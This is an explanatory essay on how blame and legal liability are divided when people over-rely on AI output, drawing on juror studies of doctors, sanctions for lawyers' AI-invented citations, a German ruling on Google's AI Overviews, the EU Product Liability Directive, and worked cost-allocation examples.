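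The size of the effect is uncertain. When both drivers made mistakes, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies, but only 2.6 points higher in the largest study, which had 2,000 participants. The crashes were also fictional, and a driver who fails to brake is different from a recruiter who doesn't read far enough down the search results.

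In the second study, some participants rated the car and others rated the company that made it. In the third, another group rated the programmer. Awad and colleagues say these ratings were similar, which may mean that people who blame a machine are really blaming the people who made it.

When people judge a doctor's liability, they also consider whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults, a representative sample, one of four scenarios. An AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor either accepted or rejected its advice. The patient was harmed in every scenario, and participants judged whether the doctor should be liable.

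Varying the kind of care as well as the doctor's decision was important because a doctor who rejects an AI's recommendation of standard care departs from both the AI's advice and normal practice. People then have two reasons to find fault with her.

Legal scholars had warned that doctors who followed non-standard advice from an AI would face more liability. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments in the United States suggest instead that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting an AI's advice. The American results may not apply everywhere, since in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability rather than jurors.

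### The incentive to agree

If jurors judge doctors this way, a doctor can protect herself by agreeing with the AI even when she thinks it is wrong. Suppose that she disagrees with its advice and is 60% sure that she is right. If she follows her own judgement, the patient will come to harm 40% of the time, and if she follows the AI, 60% of the time. Suppose also that jurors would hold her liable for 70% of the harm that followed from rejecting the advice, but only 40% of the harm that followed from accepting it. Her risk of liability is then

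- 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% if she rejects the advice
- 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% if she accepts it

She is safer following the AI, although this is worse for the patient. She would have to be about 64% sure of her own judgement before rejecting the advice would be safer for her. These figures are invented, but the same conflict can arise whenever jurors judge rejection more harshly than acceptance.

*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* warns that doctors could become liable for ignoring AI if using it becomes standard care, and that this may pressure them to defer to it. Doctors seem to be aware of this danger, but they don't expect agreeing with the AI to protect them completely. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one doctor interviewed about psychiatry said of responsibility for an AI's mistake,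 "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor."

The car experiments suggest a different incentive for companies. In the second study, participants gave the machine or its maker an average rating of 75.6 when a fully automated car failed to avoid a pedestrian, but 59.5 when a human was supposed to step in. A company could therefore reduce its blame by adding a human supervisor, even one who rarely prevents accidents. Together, these incentives could lead companies to insist that a person has the final say, while that person finds it safest to agree with the machine.

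### How much of the blame is the recruiter's?

On most of these positions, the recruiter is at least partly to blame for hiring the applicant without a licence, because she had his CV in front of her and could easily have checked it. Elish's argument is a reason to examine the software as well. If it scored him highly without checking for a required licence, the provider may also have made an avoidable mistake.

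They disagree more about number 57. If the software learned to penalise employment gaps from recruiters' past choices, Matthias might say nobody is to blame, because nobody wrote or predicted the rule. Simpson and Müller would accept that only if the companies had taken proper precautions, which should include testing for this kind of mistake. Elish would look at the provider and the employer before blaming the recruiter. A defender of tracing would ask whether the recruiter had time to look further down the list and any reason to think she should.

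The *Straits Times* article "Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI" points out that blaming whoever made the final decision may not lead to the right structural changes. If the employer dismisses the recruiter but keeps the software and the workload, her replacement will probably miss the same applicants.

The recruiter would deserve much more blame if a colleague had told her that the software marks down gaps in employment, and if she could have found the affected applicants with a five-minute search. She would then have had both the knowledge and the control to help number 57. If she had reported the problem to her manager, and the manager had told her to keep using only the top ten, most of the blame would be the manager's.

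## Who pays for the harm, and which rule would prevent most of it?

Blaming the recruiter does not give the applicant ranked 57th a job or compensation. Liability can help because it makes someone pay for the harm and gives people who expect to pay for mistakes a reason to prevent them. Judges already hold professionals liable for acting on bad output from a tool, and the rules for the companies that build these tools are changing quickly.

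### Doctors who follow bad advice

A patient whose doctor followed bad advice from software would usually have to sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. In England, a doctor isn't negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, provided the court is satisfied that it has a logical basis.

Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. The department's guideline is to use an AI system for patients with chest pain, and she believes the system is more accurate than the average heart specialist. The system estimates that one patient has a 76% chance of having condition A, a 13% chance of B, and an 11% chance of one of eight others. She treats him for A, but he actually has E, and the treatment for A is very risky for people with E.

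By the usual standard, the doctor was negligent if an emergency specialist would have made the right decision. Holm and colleagues object that her working conditions made a mistake likely, because she had little time and had been told to trust the system. They argue that doctors in her position are usually not negligent when they over-rely on it.

That is fair to the doctor, but if nobody was negligent, nobody has to pay the patient. Holm and colleagues point out that an accurate system could reduce the number of patients harmed while making it harder for each of them to get compensation.

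The patient could also sue the hospital, which in England is liable for its doctors' negligence and has its own duty to provide a safe system of care. A claim under the second duty suits cases of automation bias better, because the patient can complain about the guideline and the workload without proving that the doctor was careless.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Judges have less sympathy for lawyers who rely on AI research tools, which sometimes invent court cases. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief didn't exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer's reply contained another false citation, and a third document he filed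 cited one more invented case.

In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla found that a lawyer who had cited fake cases in a brief had acted in bad faith. He knew the cases might well be fake and avoided finding out, so she didn't have to find that he knew they were. She entered a default judgment against his client, which had not written the brief, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had exposed the citations, which may be less than the client lost.

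Most penalties are much smaller. Vaquill AI, a company that sells legal data, analysed a public database of such cases in October 2026. It found 587 American entries involving lawyers, 158 of which recorded a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment was $3,000.

Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database, had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools. But the database grew by 150 cases between 12 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of those must have come from earlier quarters. Recent quarterly counts will probably rise as he finds more cases.

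In Britain, Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

These figures don't show how often lawyers over-rely on AI, because nobody knows how many filings involve it. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases* that he doesn't track every fake citation. The database records errors of commission and probably misses most errors of omission. If a research tool ranks a helpful precedent so low that the lawyer never reads it, the judge and the client will probably never find out.

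Buying a specialist product is no defence. Legal research tools gave false or invented information 17% to 33% of the time in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In an April 2026 case involving a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product made for lawyers, a federal appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted companies.

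This strictness is reasonable, because looking up a citation takes minutes and catches almost every invented case. Dividing the fault is harder when several lawyers sign the same brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000. The third said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he accepted responsibility for its errors.

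### What Europe's new product liability law covers

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault and extends this liability to AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. It applies to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026.

Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It covers apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

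The patient in the chest pain example would have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him, but he would no longer have to prove that the software company was careless. If technical complexity made this excessively difficult, a court could presume the defect, the causal link or both. It could also order the company to disclose evidence in an understandable form. The doctor's own mistake wouldn't reduce what the company owed the patient.

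But a wrong answer doesn't prove a defect. Holm and colleagues describe two systems that each identify 97% of patients with a certain cancer. Each misses patients the other identifies, yet neither system is worse. Their paper concerned older British law, but the new directive also treats a product as defective only if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. A company whose software misses 3% of patients with the cancer may therefore owe those patients nothing, though its position is weaker if the software systematically fails on one group of patients.

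The directive also covers only certain kinds of harm. According to Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, Germany's justice ministry explains that product liability concerns injury and property damage, so it wouldn't apply to bad career advice from a language model. The directive adds medically recognised psychological injury and loss of data. The applicant at number 57 lost a chance at a job, which the directive doesn't cover, and someone who bought the wrong car on an AI assistant's advice would probably have no claim either.

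An organisation that substantially modifies software it has bought and then puts it on the market can become liable as its manufacturer, according to the Bundestag's *Erste Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Computer Weekly suggests that training an AI on one's own data might count as such a modification. A hospital group that retrained a diagnostic tool on its own patients' data and supplied it to other hospitals might therefore be liable as the tool's manufacturer.

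The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue people and companies whose fault led an AI system to cause harm, but withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have done little for people harmed by a ranked list, because its introductory text excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice and a person made the decision, on the grounds that the harm could be traced to that person. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that tracing the harm to that person is enough.

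### False statements in AI search summaries

A search tool can harm the reputation of someone who has never used it. Two Munich publishers found that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, linked them to scams. The false claims included allegations that the publishers lured customers into subscription traps and ignored their enquiries, according to the judgment (LG München I, 2026). The summary had drawn on a warning about a different company (UTS, 2026).

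Google argued that it was a search engine passing on other people's content. European law generally protects search companies from liability for what they list, unless they learn of an obvious violation and fail to act. The court instead treated the summary as Google's own content because the software had written something new from its sources, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

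On 28 May 2026, the court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google from repeating the claims. It was the first German ruling of its kind, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reports that Google said in June that it planned to appeal. The injunction stops the statements but doesn't compensate the publishers for lost customers.

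American claimants face different rules. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT could be wrong. The journalist had also checked the claim and didn't believe it.

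### What "check important information" does in law

A notice telling people to check important information can help a provider in two ways. It can affect what a reasonable reader takes an answer to mean, as it did in Georgia. It can also count against a user who relied on the answer and later sues, because it gave her reason to check. But in the EU, a provider can't use a notice or a contract to exclude its liability to someone injured by a defective product.

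A notice is a much weaker defense against claims by people who never saw it. Google told the Munich court that users could check a summary by following its links. The judges replied that the summary was a self-contained statement with no hint that it might be unreliable, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026). Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* also reports the objection that summaries would be pointless if users had to check all of them.

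That last argument is slightly overstated, since a summary can save time on ten trivial questions even if the user checks the eleventh. The better reply to Google is that the people who could check had little reason to. A shopper who reads a false claim that a publisher runs scams can buy a book elsewhere and lose almost nothing, but the publisher loses a sale.

The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested had mixed effects on errors, so a provider can use a warning to shift costs to users without preventing much harm.

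### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence. In its modern form, someone is careless if she skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the loss

The earlier calculation of whether the recruiter should check has the same form as the Hand formula. But the formula is about one person's precautions, and often several people could have prevented the same harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

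Suppose the top result of a search is wrong 5% of the time and each error costs $1,000. The provider can cut the error rate to 2% by spending $5 per search. The user can check the result for $10. The table shows the average cost per search, including precautions and the remaining harm, when the user's checks catch 80% of errors and when automation bias lowers that to 30%.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Total cost if checks catch 80% | Total cost if checks catch 30% |
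|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Provider only | $5 | $25 | $25 |
| User only | $10 | $20 | $45 |
| Both | $15 | $19 | $29 |

If the user's checks catch 80% of errors, the provider and the user should both take care, though the user's checks alone are almost as good. If the user's checks catch 30%, the provider should take care and the user shouldn't check.

The Hand formula can mislead when the provider has taken no precautions. If a user skips a $10 check that would catch only 30% of errors but prevent $15 of harm, a court that looked only at her conduct could call her careless, even though the provider could have prevented $30 of harm for $5.

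With these costs, the best arrangement depends on how many errors the user's checks catch:

- below 50%, provider care alone is cheapest
- between 50% and about 83%, both should take care
- above about 83%, user care alone is cheapest

This helps explain why it makes sense to hold lawyers responsible for invented citations, since they can catch nearly all of them by looking up the cases. But even the most experienced radiologists tested by Dratsch and colleagues usually misread the image when the suggestion was wrong. They would have misread some of those images anyway, but the result suggests that relying on their checks alone would be a mistake. The recruiter would almost never catch a mistake about applicant number 57, even by reading a few extra applications at random.

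### What the example assumes

The result depends on every error costing $1,000. Suppose instead that an error costs $1,000 in only one search in ten and nothing in the rest. Improving every search would bring the average cost per search to $7, compared with $5 for doing nothing. The user has an advantage because she knows what she wants the answer for. Checking only the searches where an error would be costly would bring the average to $2 if her checks caught 80% of errors, or $4.50 if they caught 30%.

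This is the best argument for notices on a general search engine, where most questions are trivial. It is much weaker for hiring software or diagnostic tools, because the provider knows that nearly every use matters. A general search engine could also take extra care with medical questions.

The example also assumes that the remaining errors are as easy for users to catch as the ones the provider removed. In 1,000 searches there are 50 errors, and a user with an 80% catch rate finds 40. If the provider removes 30 of those 40, she catches only half of the remaining 20. The total with both taking care is then $25, worse than the $20 with the user alone, so a provider helps most by fixing the errors that users miss.

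The example leaves out the right answers that people reject when they check. It also assumes the service won't change, though a provider facing large claims might stop answering useful questions. Because the figures are invented, the example can't show who should pay in a particular industry, but it does identify what a legislator would have to measure, above all how many errors real users catch in the time they have.

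### Five ways to divide the cost

| Rule | Effect on checking | Effect on design | Effect on injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| User pays if negligent | Encourages it, even where it catches little | Weak pressure on the provider | No payment if the user acted reasonably |
| Provider pays for every error | May weaken it | Strong pressure to reduce errors | Easier claims, but they must show the tool was wrong |
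| Employing organisation pays | Encourages time, training and spot checks | Indirect pressure, through what it buys | A defendant who can usually pay |
| Those at fault share the cost | Encourages it if courts set clear standards | Some pressure | Fair in principle, often slow and expensive |
| Fund pays without proof of fault | Little effect on its own | Little, unless the fund recovers money from providers | Quickest and most certain payment |

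The second rule is stricter than the EU directive, under which providers pay only for defects. Suppose that people in the example are entitled to expect an error rate of 2%. A provider at 5% would be liable, so it would have a strong reason to spend the $5. Once it reached 2%, it would owe nothing for the remaining errors, and the people harmed by those errors would bear the loss, an average of $20 per search.

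Making the organisation pay is attractive because it controls the workload and sees many decisions. It can discover that strong applicants often rank low, which one recruiter may never notice, and it can demand better software. However, if it is liable only when an employee was negligent, the patient in the chest pain case could again receive no compensation. The organisation needs its own duty, such as to test the tool and allow enough time for checking.

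Sharing the cost of harm can weaken everyone's reason to take care. Suppose a fixed rule made the user pay 40% of every loss. If the provider is already taking care, a check that costs the user $10 and catches 80% of errors would prevent an average loss of $16, so it is worth doing. But the user would save only 40% of the $16, or $6.40, so she would skip the check. Courts can avoid this by making her pay only if she failed to take a precaution they had clearly required.

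New Zealand has compensated people for injuries without proof of fault since 1974. Patients can't sue for damages, but they receive payments for injuries that were not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of their treatment. Workers' levies and taxes pay for the scheme. Holm and colleagues propose something similar for medical AI, possibly with contributions from the companies that make it. The patient with condition E would have to show only that he suffered an unexpected injury, not whether the doctor, the data or the software was at fault.

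The usual objections are cost and weaker deterrence. Reforms that made claiming easier in New Zealand also made the scheme more expensive. To preserve deterrence, Holm and colleagues suggest that the fund take over patients' claims and recover money from developers whose design was to blame. The fund could do this better than a single patient because it would handle many injury claims involving the same tool.

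A compensation fund fits hiring poorly. Rejection is the usual outcome of a job application, so the applicant ranked 57th can't point to an unexpected injury. A fund could pay her only after someone had shown that the ranking was unfair, which is also the hard part of a lawsuit.

### Would users become careless?

A user who knows that the provider will pay for every mistake has less reason to check. In the example, if checks catch 80% of errors, the total cost rises from $19 to $25 when users stop checking.

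But wrongly putting the cost on the user can be a worse mistake. If only the user pays and her checks catch 30% of errors, the provider has no financial reason to improve the tool, and the total cost per search is $45 instead of $25. A legislator who doesn't know which catch rate is right therefore risks wasting $6 per search by putting the cost on the provider, and $20 by putting it on the user.

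Users have other reasons to check the results. A doctor can lose her licence, a lawyer can face sanctions, and an injured user may receive less compensation if she was at fault, as the EU directive allows. A provider that pays for errors also has a reason to help users catch them, for example by showing the line in a CV that supports a high rank.

The objection is stronger when people could easily check a tool's output but wouldn't. If a lawyer could make the software company pay for every invented citation, he might stop looking citations up, even though looking them up would take less effort than any improvement to the software. For such tasks, the user should keep a duty to check even if the provider also pays.

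### Records that a fair division needs

None of these rules except a no-fault fund works well if nobody can reconstruct what happened. Suppose the applicant ranked 57th sues. A copy of the list as the recruiter saw it would show that the software had not removed her and where it had ranked her. A record of which applications the recruiter opened, and how long the recruiter spent, would show whether anyone had considered her and whether the recruiter could have read further.

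Which defendant is responsible depends on these facts. If the recruiter opened number 57's application and spent five minutes on it, the decision was probably hers. If her manager allowed her only half an hour and she opened ten applications in that time, the employer bears more responsibility. If the software marked the applicant down for a gap in employment, the court also needs to know who switched that rule on and which version of the software was running.

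People's memories are a poor substitute, as Mosier and colleagues found with pilots. Running the search again may not help either. During the Munich dispute, Google's software was producing different summaries for similar searches, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

The EU directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence, but a company can't hand over a list it never saved. The Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) describes a hearing on the German law in which consumer advocates wanted people to be able to demand evidence before they sue, while a business group worried about trade secrets. When records are missing, lawmakers could have courts presume against whichever company should have kept them. Otherwise, employers and providers have a reason not to keep records that might be used against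 them.

Detailed records also let an employer monitor its staff, and they are easy to misread. For example, an application may stay open while the recruiter makes coffee, and an experienced reviewer may spot a missing licence in five seconds. An employer could limit the monitoring by using the records only for audits and complaints.

Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems will have to log events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. For remote face searches, the logs must at least identify the database, the image that led to a match and the people who verified it. The Act doesn't expressly require a copy of the ranked candidates or a record of which ones the reviewer examined. Six months may also be too short, since Robert Dillon's case over his arrest in Florida reached court nearly two years later.
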